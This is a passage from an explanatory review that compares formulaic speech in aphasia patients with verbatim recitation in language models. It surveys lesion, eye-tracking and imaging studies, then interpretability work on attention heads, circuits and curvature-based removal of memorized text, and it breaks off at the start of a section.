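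The team takes apraxia's contribution to the model as a sign that formulaic language depends on the motor system. But 71.6% of the people with Broca's aphasia had apraxia, compared with 27.7% of those with anomic aphasia, a fluent kind in which the main trouble is finding words. Apraxia would therefore help a model identify nonfluent aphasia even if it had nothing to do with formulas.

### Phrase frequency and the brain's connections

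Duh, Sederias and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering hidden pathways*, looked at the connections between brain regions, not just the location of damage. They studied 36 people with aphasia at least a year after a left-hemisphere stroke. Each participant described four complicated pictures, and a program checked every two-word combination in the descriptions against a corpus of spoken British English, recording how common the pair was and how strongly its words were associated.

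The second measure is a t-score, which corpus linguists usually calculate as

t = (O − E) / √O

where O is how often the pair occurs and E is how often it would occur if words combined at random. A pair that occurs 400 times, when chance predicts 40, scores 360/20, or 18. A high score means that the words are strongly associated, and Duh and colleagues treat such pairs as likelier to come out as a unit.

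The team estimated the damage to each person's white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions, by laying the lesion over an atlas of connections in healthy brains. They kept a connection if more than 70% of it seemed to remain. The efficiency between two regions is 1 divided by the number of steps on the shortest path between them. If region A connects to B and B to C, the three pairs have efficiencies of 1, 1 and ½, which average 0.83. If a lesion cuts the link between B and C, only A and B remain connected, and the average falls to 0.33.

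Among 36 people, those with less efficient language networks used word pairs that were more common and more strongly associated. The correlations were around −0.5 after the team controlled for lesion size, which is moderately strong but leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. People who used more strongly associated pairs also tended to have lower efficiency in a network that supports many kinds of demanding tasks, including non-verbal ones. The team tentatively suggests that less typical word pairs rely more on this general network.

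This fits the single-capacity explanation at least as well as the dual-process account. When damage impairs the ability to compose sentences, people fall back on word combinations that take less effort, whether or not those combinations have their own pathway. The study could not test the claim about the right hemisphere, because all participants had left-hemisphere damage and only one had also had a right-hemisphere stroke. Duh and colleagues cite earlier proposals that the right hemisphere helps with less formulaic language, which is nearly the reverse of the dual-process account. The study also estimated brain connections from an atlas, so its estimates would miss differences between people that existed before the stroke.

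The frequency measure also differs from what Jackson had in mind. "Of the" is one of the most common word pairs in English, but few people would call it a formula. Speakers also recognize many proverbs that they seldom hear, so a patient who relied on proverbs could score as more inventive than one who composed plain new sentences.

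## How healthy speakers store familiar phrases

According to the dual-process account, healthy speakers also store familiar phrases whole and process them separately from new sentences. Other researchers reject both claims and treat familiarity as a matter of degree. They think every sequence of words leaves some trace in memory, stronger for "how are you" than for "I walked back to the house", and that a single system handles them all. If they are right, a patient who can still say "how are you" is using the most practised part of a damaged system rather than a second system that escaped damage.

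### Evidence that people retrieve phrases whole

The linguist Alison Wray and her co-author Perkins published a widely used definition of formulaic sequences in 2000. As quoted by Orlik (2017), it says that a formulaic sequence "is, or appears to be, prefabricated", meaning that speakers retrieve it "whole from memory at the time of use" rather than building it by grammar. Because of the words "or appears to be", a researcher can call a phrase formulaic without knowing how anyone stores it. Wray's *Formulaic sequences as a regulatory mechanism for cognitive perturbations* (2017) applies the term even more loosely, to any string of words that there is some reason to consider a unit, such as its meaning, its frequency or how fast people process it. A study can therefore show that patients use many formulaic sequences without showing that they retrieve any of them whole.

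Idioms are the clearest candidates for storage, since nobody could work out from the words alone that "bit the bullet" means "accepted something painful." Linguists have traditionally divided knowledge of a language into a lexicon, the words a speaker has memorized, and a grammar, the rules for combining them. As Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2022) explain in *Models of Language and Multiword Expressions*, defenders of this division put idioms in the lexicon, as if they were long words. Dual-system theories, including Van Lancker Sidtis's, add a large store of other common phrases, which people use whole even when they could build them from rules.

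Most of the evidence for such a store is about speed. Carrol and Conklin (2020), in *Is All Formulaic Language Created Equal?*, tracked people's eyes as they read three kinds of phrase: idioms, pairs with a fixed order such as "salt and pepper", and words that often occur together, such as "strong coffee". Readers spent less time on all three than on comparable non-formulaic phrases. Siyanova-Chanturia, Conklin and van Heuven (2011), in *Seeing a Phrase "Time and Again" Matters*, made a tighter comparison, between "bride and groom" and "groom and bride", which have the same words, grammar and meaning. People read the usual order faster, and according to Carrol and Conklin, the phrase's frequency explained only part of the difference.

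Supporters of whole retrieval also point out that speakers pause less inside formulas. The last word of a formula also produces a smaller N400, an electrical brain response that tends to shrink when a word is easier to process. But as with the familiar cues that Lum and Ellis gave their patients, the words may just be easy to predict, even if speakers don't store the phrase as a block. Siyanova (2015), in *On the 'holistic' nature of formulaic language*, therefore warns against treating faster processing as proof of whole storage.

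Some experiments suggest that the parts of a familiar phrase remain available. Carrol and Conklin describe one in which people read "provide" and "information" faster than a control pair even when other words separated them, as in "provide some of the information", which is unlikely to be stored as a block. Idioms can also influence the grammar of what people say next. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen cite evidence that "pull off a robbery" makes people more likely to say "pull off my sweatshirt" than "pull my sweatshirt off". If speakers retrieved the idiom as an unanalysed block, they would have no word order to carry over.

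Hybrid models are meant to explain both kinds of evidence. In these models, an idiom has its own entry in memory, but people also process its individual words and grammar. Damage to the systems that process words and grammar could then impair idioms as well as new sentences, so storing an idiom as a unit does not guarantee that it is processed by a separate route.

### Frequency effects in ordinary phrases

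In *More than words*, Arnon and Snider (2010) tested four-word phrases whose meaning follows from their words, such as "don't have to worry". People processed the more common phrases faster, and the frequency of the individual words or shorter parts could not account for this. The effect appeared among rare, mid-frequency and common phrases. A strict division between lexicon and grammar can treat idioms as exceptions, but this effect in ordinary phrases is harder for it to explain.

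If people store words and build every regular phrase from rules, they should find common words faster than rare ones, because each use strengthens the memory of a word. But they would have no stored memory of "don't have to worry", so the time they take to process it should depend on its four words and the rules that join them, regardless of how often those words have occurred together. Michael Ullman's version of the theory treats a frequency effect as evidence that an item is stored. By that test, people have stored many phrases that their grammar could have built.

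Contreras Kallens and Christiansen report that a continuous measure of frequency fitted Arnon and Snider's data better than a division into two groups, and that other experiments on recognition, recall and picture naming also found gradual effects. If people stored phrases above some threshold of frequency and built the rest, speed should instead jump at the threshold.

This is weaker evidence against a threshold than it appears, because people may not all have stored the same phrases. Suppose that recognizing a phrase takes 900 milliseconds for someone who has stored it and 1,000 for someone who has to build it. If 20% of participants have stored a rare phrase, 50% a moderately common one and 80% a common one, the average times are 980, 950 and 920 milliseconds. The averages fall smoothly even though each participant has either stored a given phrase or not. To tell the two accounts apart,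 an experimenter would need to test each person many times and check whether their recognition times cluster around two values. The evidence from idioms is less open to this objection, since most adults have presumably stored the common ones.

One finding does look like a threshold. Corpus linguists often measure the association between two words by their mutual information:

MI = log₂(O / E)

As in the t-score, O is the number of times the pair occurs and E is the number of times chance predicts. Linguists are usually interested in pairs that score at least 3, meaning they occur at least eight times as often as chance predicts. Carrol and Conklin describe an experiment in which seeing the first word helped people recognize the second only when the pair scored above 6, or more than 64 times chance. However, the experiment may have been too small to detect a weaker effect at lower scores.

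Studies of speaking are more relevant to aphasia, but their results are mixed. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen cite a study in which the frequency of a phrase and the frequency of its words both affected how people produced it. Word frequency mattered less in common phrases but still had an effect in the most common quarter, so speakers apparently still processed the separate words. *Phrase Frequency Effects in Language Production*, by contrast, reports that the time people took to begin a phrase depended on the frequency of the whole phrase and not on that of the object's name, which is closer to what we would expect if speakers retrieve phrases whole.

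Contreras Kallens and Christiansen conclude that a single system handles everything from idioms to new sentences. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as a system that predicts text without a separate lexicon and grammar. But a system with no built-in division might still develop one as it learns. Reading-speed experiments also can't rule out that adults use different brain regions for familiar phrases and new ones.

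### Blood flow during formulaic speech

Sidtis and colleagues looked for a difference of this kind in 16 healthy, right-handed people. Each person spoke twice for 60 seconds on a topic of their choice while a PET scanner measured blood flow in the brain. The team then tested whether blood flow in two regions on each side of the brain could predict the share of words that were in speech formulas. The regions were the inferior frontal region, which on the left is closely associated with producing sentences, and the head of the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia.

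Speakers used more formulas when blood flow was higher in the right frontal region and lower in the left caudate. The standardized weights were +0.37 and −0.37, so if caudate flow stayed the same, formula use rose by 0.37 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in right frontal flow. In a separate analysis, the share of propositional words rose with left frontal flow (+0.51) and fell with right frontal flow (−0.44).

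The frontal results fit the dual-process account, but they rest on very little formulaic speech. Monologues averaged 158 words, of which about five (3.3%) belonged to speech formulas. The standard deviation was 3.0 percentage points, so a weight of 0.37 corresponds to about 1.1 points. That is fewer than two words per monologue, which is less than one additional "how are you" would contribute.

The reported statistics also make the result look stronger than it is. The team reports F(2, 29) = 7.45 and p = 0.002, where p is the probability of a result at least this strong if blood flow and formula use were unrelated. In a regression with two predictors, the second number in brackets is the number of observations minus three, so there were 32 observations. The analysis therefore treated two scans from each of 16 people as if they came from 32 people. Two monologues by the same person are likely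 to be similar, so the second adds less information than a monologue by someone new.

The F value implies that the two regions explained about 34% of the variation in formula use. If they had explained the same proportion with only 16 observations, p would have been about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The appropriate p value is probably between 0.002 and 0.07. That range doesn't account for the analysis having selected its predictors from several candidate regions, which tends to make p too small.

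Earlier scans had found changes on both sides of the brain for both automatic and propositional speech. Sidtis and colleagues say they developed their method because scans often disagreed with observations of patients. The method's agreement with those observations is therefore less independent than if they had chosen it for other reasons.

The caudate result also doesn't fit easily with the case of the man who could no longer recite his prayers after damage to the right basal ganglia. In the healthy speakers, lower blood flow in the left caudate predicted greater use of formulas. The team suggests that the caudate on each side inhibits activity so that one hemisphere can take control. That could explain the negative relationship, but blood flow measurements can't show what the caudate was doing.

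### Practising two sentences 1,800 times

Everyday formulas differ from other speech in meaning and social use as well as in familiarity. To study the effect of practice, Jeremy Skipper and colleagues, in *Reorganization of the Neurobiology of Language After Sentence Overlearning*, had 12 participants aged 21 to 25 each overlearn two ordinary sentences, such as "At the pub, he ordered another mug of beer". Participants listened to each sentence and repeated it aloud 30 times, twice a day for 15 days, for a total of 900 repetitions per sentence. Before and after the training, they listened to their two sentences and 60 new ones during fMRI scans, which track blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

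After training, the practised sentences produced more activity in sensorimotor regions on both sides of the brain, which overlapped with the regions participants used to say new sentences aloud. The practised sentences also produced less activity than before in the upper temporal regions that respond to new sentences, and in some places it fell to around zero. Responses to new sentences changed much less between the two scans.

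Participants also became faster at supplying a missing last word. Their time fell by 2.1 seconds for practised sentences and by 1.0 second for new ones, so almost half of the improvement on practised sentences may have come from getting used to the task.

The team also reports a 45% change in which brain regions were active together, but this figure is hard to interpret. The researchers counted links that appeared in only one of the two scans and tested whether the change differed from zero. Noise alone would make some links appear or disappear, and the team gives no corresponding figure for the new sentences.

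The study's main limitation is that participants only listened to the practised sentences in the scanner and never said them, so the results can't show that people produce them by a different route. Participants may also have silently spoken along with sentences they had repeated 900 times, which could activate speech regions without replacing the usual route for understanding. Silent speech is a weaker explanation for the fall in temporal activity, but listeners who know every word in advance may have less to analyse.

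The two imaging studies agree only loosely about which regions matter. Skipper and colleagues also found increased activity in the right inferior frontal region, but they emphasize sensorimotor regions on both sides of the brain. Caudate activity rose after practice, whereas lower blood flow in the left caudate was associated with more formulas in the monologues. These results don't necessarily conflict, since one study measured listening and the other speaking.

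Skipper and colleagues compare their results with studies of people learning sequences of movements, in which long practice shifts activity from regions for attention and control toward regions that run the movement automatically. If speech works the same way, practice can move a sentence from one system to another, even when the sentence has no idiomatic meaning or social use. The shift may begin early, since in the first scan, before any practice at home, the two sentences that participants heard 60 times each already produced more sensorimotor activity than the new ones.

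Repetition may not be the only way to acquire a separate route. Cutler (2020) distinguishes expressions that learners first reconstruct word by word and later process whole from expressions that they learn whole from the start. But if repetition usually creates the route, a comparison between people and language models has to consider how often a passage appears in the model's training data. Failing to find separate machinery for a rare passage would be weak evidence that a common one lacks it too.

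Repetition may also work differently in models, since the repeated stories in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments remained entangled with general language ability. A better test would be to train copies of a model on the same passage different numbers of times, then damage each copy's ability to compose new text. If repetition creates a separate route, the copies trained on the passage more often should lose less of their ability to recite it, even after controlling for how strongly each copy had memorized it.

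## Where recitation happens inside a model

Researchers can read every weight in a language model and change any signal that passes through it, which nobody can do with a patient's brain. They study recitation in three main ways. Each tests something slightly different, so the results don't always agree.

### Gradients, patching and circuits

A gradient measures how fast the prediction error on a passage changes as one weight changes. If raising a weight by 0.001 raises the error by 0.002, the gradient is 2. Researchers can compute the gradients of all the weights at once, so this method takes little compute. But a large gradient only means that the prediction is sensitive to the weight. A weight that passes information along can have a large gradient even if it stores nothing about the passage.

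Activation patching tests whether part of a model helps cause a particular output. Activations are the signals a model computes from a particular prompt, whereas its weights stay the same for every prompt. Researchers run the model on two prompts and insert an activation from one run into the other. Suppose a model continues "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four, Privet" with "Drive", but stops doing so when researchers replace one attention head's output with that head's output for an unrelated sentence. The head must have contributed to "Drive". Researchers can also set an output to zero, but later layers then receive signals unlike any they received in training, and the model may fail for reasons largely unrelated to the passage.

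Circuit discovery applies the same idea to the connections between components. GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, has about 32,500 connections. Patching each one separately would be slow, so researchers often estimate the effect from gradients. If a connection's signal is 0.5 higher in one run than in the other, and the score for "Drive" rises by 2 for each unit of signal, the estimated effect is 1. Researchers then look for the smallest set of connections that reproduces most of the behaviour. The estimate can be wrong if the score doesn't change in proportion to the signal, and a different pair of prompts can give a different circuit.

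### Early work on idioms

In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) looked for text that a model could complete only from memory. They required that the last word be the only correct one in any normal context and that it depend on the whole prompt. "Crying over spilt" meets both criteria, because a model reasoning from meaning could equally well choose "water" or "juice". "It's raining cats and" fails the second, because "cats" alone suggests "dogs". Filtering several collections left 814 idioms, of which GPT-2 medium completed 364.

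The team then converted the model's internal state after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. For memorized idioms, they found two stages. In the early layers, the correct word climbed from a rank in the thousands to near the top, but its probability stayed close to zero. In the later layers, its probability rose steeply to more than 60%. For idioms the model didn't know and for snippets of Wikipedia, the stages were much less distinct and the final probability was about 20%.

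Haviv and colleagues tested which layers mattered for recalling 100 memorized idioms. An MLP layer's output is a sum of thousands of small contributions, and they set all but the ten largest to zero. In the first layer, this changed the model's predicted word for every idiom. The effect shrank quickly over the first ten layers, and in the upper layers the intervention rarely changed the word, though it made the model less confident. They concluded that models store and retrieve memorized text in their early layers.

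The steep rise in probability could reflect certainty rather than memory, because a memorized idiom has one acceptable ending while a snippet of Wikipedia usually has several. A better comparison would use new text with only one possible next word, such as a name that the model has to copy from earlier in the prompt. The intervention also used only memorized idioms, so it can't show that early layers matter more for idioms than for other text. Haviv and colleagues found the same two stages when GPT-2 completed 786 factual statements, which extends the result beyond idioms but doesn't solve either problem.

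Later work also generally points to early layers, though most of it studies how models interpret idioms, not how they produce them. A survey by Miletić and Schulte im Walde (2024), *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models*, found that models represent the meaning of idioms, compounds and similar phrases inconsistently and mostly in early layers. The survey describes a study of translation models in which the words of a figurative idiom attended more to one another and less to the surrounding sentence, as if the model were treating the idiom as a unit.

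More recent studies have looked for the attention heads involved. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) examined Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google. Information moved between the words of an idiom in layers 0 to 2, and the model combined it into the figurative meaning in layers 3 to 5. Some heads were active for many different idioms. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) disabled heads one at a time. For some heads, this made the figurative reading less likely and the literal one more likely.

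This is evidence of specialized machinery for understanding, not recitation. The man with damage to his right basal ganglia understood prayers and rhymes that he could not say, so studying a model's idiom heads may likewise reveal little about how it recites a page.

### A head that attends to rare words

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied longer passages. They gave GPT-Neo 125M the first 50 tokens of 13,450 paragraphs from its training data. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 paragraphs and matched ten or fewer for 12,422.

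Gradients were smaller overall for memorized paragraphs, as one would expect when a model already predicts a text well, but a larger share of them was in the lower layers. Attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out. It attended mostly to the rarest words in a paragraph, and the correlation between a word's frequency and the attention it received was −0.97.

Rare words also mattered in a separate test that replaced one token of the prompt at a time. In one paragraph, a newsletter notice, changing "email" shortened the exact recitation by 45 tokens, although the word came about 20 tokens before the recitation began. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by its set of rare words and use that set to look up the rest.

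Head 2 looks like a general component that recitation needs, rather than the place where the model stores its memorized text. Its correlation with word frequency was measured across all the paragraphs, only about 3% of which the model had memorized, so the head picks out rare words whether or not the model is reciting. Stoehr and colleagues describe memorization as spread over many layers and components, and their patching experiments pointed to different components than their gradients did.

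In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they chose 128 sequences, half of which the model could recite, and estimated how training at different stages had changed its prediction error on each sequence. They excluded code and repetitive text.

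Their results confirm several earlier findings. Learning related to memorization was spread across the model but peaked in the lower layers, and more of it was in the MLP layers than in attention. They could stop the recitations in models of up to a billion weights by disabling a single attention head. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) also reports less recitation after pruning attention heads.

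Learning is concentrated in MLP layers, yet disabling one attention head can stop recitation. One explanation is that the MLP layers store the passages, while the head is needed to identify which passage is in the input. If a hundred passages each had their own entries in the MLP layers but all depended on the same head, disabling that head would stop all hundred recitations without erasing any of the entries.

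Eichin and colleagues also measured how training on other text affected the passages. They scored how closely the direction of each weight update matched the direction that would most reduce the error on a passage, from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for unrelated directions, to −1 for opposite ones. For passages that the model could recite and that occurred more than five times in the training data, updates from other text had negative scores, especially in the lowest layers. This other training was therefore constantly weakening the model's memory of the passages, and the model had to be trained on them again to retain them.

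This counts against the argument that unrelated training does not affect recitation because the relevant neurons stay inactive. If they were inactive, the scores would be close to zero, as they were for recited passages that had occurred five times or fewer. However, the erosion was weaker in larger models, and all the training was pretraining. The team also had to simulate the updates because the Pythia developers did not release all the information needed to reconstruct them.

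### Recitation with general machinery

Huang and colleagues made the most detailed case for shared machinery in a 2024 study of Pythia. They continued training from one saved copy of a Pythia model in two separate runs on the same data, but inserted new passages at fixed intervals in one run. The resulting models differed only in whether they had seen those passages. Most earlier researchers had compared passages that a model had memorized with others that it hadn't, and these can differ in many ways. The inserted passages came from sources such as news, novels and code published after Pythia's training data was collected. The team also inserted versions with the tokens shuffled.

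Models that had completed more pretraining memorized longer stretches of the inserted passages, and they usually memorized normal text better than shuffled text. Both results would be surprising if memorization simply attached a string to a unique label, since shuffled text is full of unusual combinations that would make good labels.

The 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model also didn't always need the exact wording of the prompt. It still continued the opening of *Harry Potter* correctly when the Dursleys lived at number ten or on Oak Street, but not when they were "glad to say" instead of "proud to say". The model therefore seems to respond to some combination of features in the prompt rather than to one particular word or address.

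Huang and colleagues replaced a model's internal state at each prompt token and layer, one at a time, with a state from unrelated text. Some memorized tokens changed, but others stayed the same no matter which state was replaced. The unchanged tokens often followed from grammar or nearby words, such as a closing bracket after an opening one. The researchers infer that a model stores information about only some of the tokens and fills in the rest as it would in any other text.

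A comparison between the two versions of a 160-million-weight model supports this. The version that had never seen the inserted passages still correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other had memorized. For the remaining tokens, the team asked whether its MLP and attention layers could do the work of the other model's. They first gave it the surrounding signals from the memorizing model, then measured how often it produced the memorized token in three conditions:

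- p(none), when the layer received its own usual input;
- p(in), when the layer received the memorizing model's input but used its own weights;
- p(out), when the team replaced the layer's output with the memorizing model's output.

The share of the layer's effect that general weights can reproduce is then

R = (p(in) − p(none)) / (p(out) − p(none))

If p(in) were 40%, p(none) 10% and p(out) 60%, R would be 30/50, or 60%. R was above 50% for most layers, but fell to around 30% for MLP layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, which probably hold more of the memorized information.

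A layer can have a high R without helping to retrieve the passage. In the two stages that Haviv and colleagues described, later layers mainly raise the probability of a word that earlier layers have already found. A model that had never seen the passage could do that equally well once it had the word. High values of R could therefore reflect a fairly small store in the lower layers, followed by general machinery that raises the word's probability. R also covers only the next token. By the fourth token, patching a single location almost never reproduced the memorized text, which suggests that no single location holds a whole passage.

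### Freezing the attention heads

In their most direct test, Huang and colleagues again inserted new passages into the training data of the 160-million-weight model, but let only the weights in the MLP layers change in one version and only those in the attention heads in another.

| How often a passage appeared | Result when attention heads could not change |
|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 examples | The model memorized about 40 tokens on average, some 80% of the length it managed when all weights could change |
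| Once in 50,000 examples | The model memorized no passage |

At the higher frequency, the model could evidently memorize new text with the attention heads it already had. The version that could change only its attention heads failed at the lower frequency too, and Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization requires changes to the MLP layers. However, the MLP layers hold 35% of this model's weights and the attention heads only 17%, so the attention-only version may have failed partly because the heads had too few weights to store the text.

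The failure at one in 50,000 is weak evidence that attention heads need to adapt when a passage is rarer, because models of this size often fail to memorize passages at that frequency even when all their weights can change.

The success at one in 10,000 shows that recitation can reuse existing attention heads. But the MLP layers could still change, so the model may have acquired some weights devoted to the passage there. Huang and colleagues also froze the heads only after 80,000 steps of pretraining, during which the model had presumably memorized many other texts. The heads might therefore have learned to help with memorization in general, rather than learning what they do from ordinary language.

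In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits each, which have no grammar or meaning to learn. Halfway through training, they replaced all the sequences with new ones. Accuracy dropped to chance, but the models then learned the new set faster than they had learned the first. The largest one-layer model could memorize some of the new sequences after a single exposure.

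They then looked at which components had improved. When a simple classifier tried to identify which of 1,000 unfamiliar sequences a model was reading, it was right more than 80% of the time using the attention heads' output and well under 50% of the time using the MLP output. They also built a hybrid from two saved copies of a one-layer model, with attention heads from the end of training and MLP layers from before the switch. The final model had forgotten the first set of sequences, but the hybrid predicted them better than chance. The MLP layers had kept information about particular sequences, and the newer attention heads could still make some use of it.

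This fits the frozen-attention test well. It also suggests that a model may have attention heads that are good at identifying sequences and use them for everything it memorizes. That would fall between having a separate route for each passage and relying on general language ability. Huang and colleagues took better memorization late in pretraining as a sign that recitation depends on general language ability, but if the model does reuse these heads, the improvement could come partly from practice at memorizing.

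Tests on random digits can't show how much of this carries over to a novel, where grammar and meaning also help. Huang and colleagues found that shuffled passages were usually harder to memorize than the originals, so language ability probably has its own effect.

### Starting a recitation and continuing it

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for a difference between how GPT-Neo 125M starts reciting a memorized passage and how it continues. They found 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could recite, and shortened each prompt until the model was about to diverge from the memorized text.

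What the model writes after that point depends on a single token. In one case, the prompt describes someone as "a South Korean fencer". The memorized text has a full stop next, but the model chooses "who". To study how recitation starts, the team compared prompts like this with similar ones where the model did choose the memorized token. To study how it continues, they compared what happened after they added the memorized token with what happened after they added the model's own choice.

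A circuit scores 1 if changing only its connections has the same effect as changing every connection in the model, and 0 if changing them has no effect. A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, scored 0.95 for starting a recitation, and one of just 14 connections scored 0.98 for continuing one. Random sets of connections scored close to zero.

The starting circuit also worked for continuation. When the team used it to disrupt recitations already under way, the memorized token remained the model's first choice in about 13% of cases, down from 97%, for a score of 1.00. The 14-connection circuit for continuing scored only 0.41 on starting. Some of that gap comes from size, because a larger circuit is more likely to include the connections used in a new task. But a 141-connection version of the continuing circuit still scored only 0.73. The starting circuit therefore appears to include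 most of what is needed for continuing, while the continuing circuit includes less of what is needed for starting.

Lasy and colleagues propose that a small trigger circuit controls when the model uses memorized text, and that the text itself is spread more widely through the model. This resembles the store and gate, except that the gate would already exist in the base model, before post-training. Post-training might then stop a recitation by adjusting that trigger.

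The circuits may partly reflect the choice of prompts, because they performed poorly when the team replaced signals with zeros or averages instead of signals from the matched prompts. Lasy and colleagues were themselves sceptical of the 14-connection circuit. Many of their examples are short biographies in a standard format, in which a nationality and a sport come before "He competed in". A circuit that determines whether a full stop or "who" comes next may therefore be selecting between two common sentence patterns rather than controlling whether the model recites.

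The circuits had similar effects on other kinds of text. Disrupting the starting circuit cut the share of memorized tokens that the model chose from 77.6% to 9.3% in computer code and from 90.5% to 5.2% in web pages. Using the circuits to restore recitation was much less successful. We would expect this if many passages share the same trigger but each has its own stored content, although breaking a behaviour is usually easier than restoring it, whatever the mechanism.

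### Guessed and recalled passages

A search for the mechanism behind recitation will give confusing results if the model guessed some of the recited passages instead of recalling them. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tried to separate guessing from recall using attention patterns in three Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion weights. They studied passages that had passed the usual recitation test with a 32-token prompt as well as passages that had failed it.

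The team trained image-recognition networks to sort passages by these patterns alone. If a category reflects a real difference in how the model uses attention, a network should learn to recognize it. An existing scheme divided recited passages into those with more than five copies in the training data, those that follow a simple template, and the rest. Including non-memorized text, that made four categories, and the score for the hardest of them was 64.7%. The best of the 54 schemes that the team tested had three categories, with a lowest score of 89.0%:

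- guessed passages, in which the second half follows a template or overlaps heavily with the first half;
- recalled passages, which the model recites although the prompt gives away much less;
- passages that the model can't recite.

Sorting passages into three categories is easier than sorting them into four, but the new scheme still did much better after Dentan and colleagues adjusted for this. Their example of a guessed passage is a list of file paths that repeats the same pattern with small changes. The recalled passage they show comes from a news report about a pilot and appeared 783 times in the training data.

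Once a passage was memorized, the number of copies didn't matter much. The team found no sign in the attention patterns that a licence with 1,000 copies used a different mechanism from one with 50. This is some evidence against the idea that repetition gradually moves a passage to a separate route, as practice may do in people. However, the team did not examine the MLP layers, where a separate store would most likely be.

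The researchers also traced which parts of the attention patterns the networks relied on. For guessed passages, these parts were mostly in the lower layers, peaking at layer 6, and often linked a token to an earlier repetition. For recalled passages, they were in the last few layers, where tokens attended to the ones just before them. Text the model couldn't recite was associated more with the middle layers.

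Dentan and colleagues use this to reinterpret the results from GPT-Neo. They found that 54% of the memorized paragraphs in Stoehr and colleagues' data were code, which is often predictable from what comes before. The emphasis on lower layers might therefore mostly reflect guessing. But Eichin and colleagues later removed code and repetitive sequences and still found that the lower layers were the most involved, so the amount of code can't be the whole explanation.

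The two findings may be compatible, because Eichin and colleagues measured where changes to the weights affect a passage, while Dentan and colleagues measured where attention patterns differ between kinds of text. A model could retrieve stored information in its lower layers and then use short-range attention in layers near the end to fit the words together.

Dentan and colleagues go further and argue that recall uses different abilities from ordinary text generation. Their method can't quite support this. It can find differences between recitation and other text, but it subtracts whatever the categories have in common, so it can't measure how much they share. Suppose that layer 20 contributes 10 units each to recalled and ordinary text, while layer 36 contributes 3 to recalled text and 1 to ordinary text. Only layer 36 would stand out, although layer 20 contributes more to both.

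### Whether "pathway" is the right word

In aphasia, a separate pathway means that a patient can produce a familiar phrase from a cue without the machinery for building sentences. None of these studies has found such a pathway in a language model. They describe something closer to stored details that the model finds and completes with machinery it also uses for other text. These details are probably mostly in the MLP layers, especially the lower ones, and many passages seem to depend on the same few attention heads.

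The term "pathway" is easier to defend for the heads and connections that start a recitation, since disrupting them can stop many passages at once. But the best-studied of these heads picks out rare words in all kinds of text. As Chater pointed out about double dissociations, a task can use some components of its own and still share nearly all the others with other tasks.

Because recitation shares parts of the model with general language ability, damage to that ability could also disrupt recitation. In Huang and colleagues' small model, general language ability could supply about a quarter of the memorized tokens. If the model stored no separate copy of those tokens, and they were scattered randomly through a passage, a model that lost its general ability would recite an average of only three tokens before its first mistake. Such a model would be unlike a patient who can say a whole prayer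 but can't form a sentence. The three-token estimate could be far too low for very common passages, because repeated training may strengthen the storage of even the tokens that the model could have guessed.

Nearly all of the interventions were also attempts to stop or restore recitation. They can show which components recitation needs, but to test whether it has a separate pathway, researchers would also have to damage ordinary text generation and check whether recitation still works.

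The models were also all fairly small, with no more than 12 billion weights. The studies of long passages used GPT-Neo or Pythia, in most cases because researchers can search their training data. Eichin and colleagues found that the single attention head and the erosion of memorized text by other training both mattered less in larger models, so the largest current models may keep memorized text more separate, or may have more room for it.

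## Removing recitation while keeping other abilities

If recitation has its own machinery, researchers should be able to remove it and leave a model that still writes and reasons normally. Several groups have tried something like this, mostly to stop models from revealing private or copyrighted text. In the best-known attempt, Merullo and colleagues ranked parts of a model's weights by loss curvature, which is how sharply prediction error rises when the weights move in a given direction. They then deleted the parts with the lowest curvature, without targeting any particular passage.

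### Why memorized text has low average curvature

A direction is a recipe for changing many weights at once, such as raising one by 0.2 and lowering another by 0.1. In a trained model, a small move along a direction has roughly this effect:

rise in error ≈ ½ × curvature × (size of move)²

Earlier studies found high curvature for individual memorized examples. If a model has memorized a passage exactly, even a slight change to the weights involved can ruin the recitation. It therefore seems odd to look for memorized text where curvature is low.

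A direction can have high curvature for one memorized passage but low curvature when averaged over many passages. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is memorized and has a curvature of 100 along a direction that no other passage uses. The average curvature along that direction is 0.1. A second direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 5 for every passage, so its average is also 5. A move of 0.1 along the first direction raises the memorized passage's error by 0.5, but the average error by only 0.0005. The same move along the second direction raises the average error by 0.025, because it raises every passage's error by that amount. The memorized passage's direction therefore ranks far below the shared one by average curvature.

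The argument assumes that each memorized passage has a mostly separate direction. If many passages relied on the same direction, their curvatures would add up and that direction would rank higher. The method should therefore find details specific to single passages and miss any mechanism that all recitation shares, such as the attention heads that many passages seem to depend on.

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on much smaller networks, where they could calculate each layer's curvature exactly. They made an image classifier memorize 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. When they kept only the 45 or so highest-curvature directions in its first layer, it stayed nearly as accurate on real photographs but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, no cut-off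 separated the two kinds of image.

They also trained a small transformer on regression problems. Deleting the low-curvature part of one MLP layer made the model worse at problems it had memorized and better at new ones. The same edit to an attention layer only hurt performance. Low curvature is therefore a useful sign of memorization in some layers, but not all.

### From covariances to an edit

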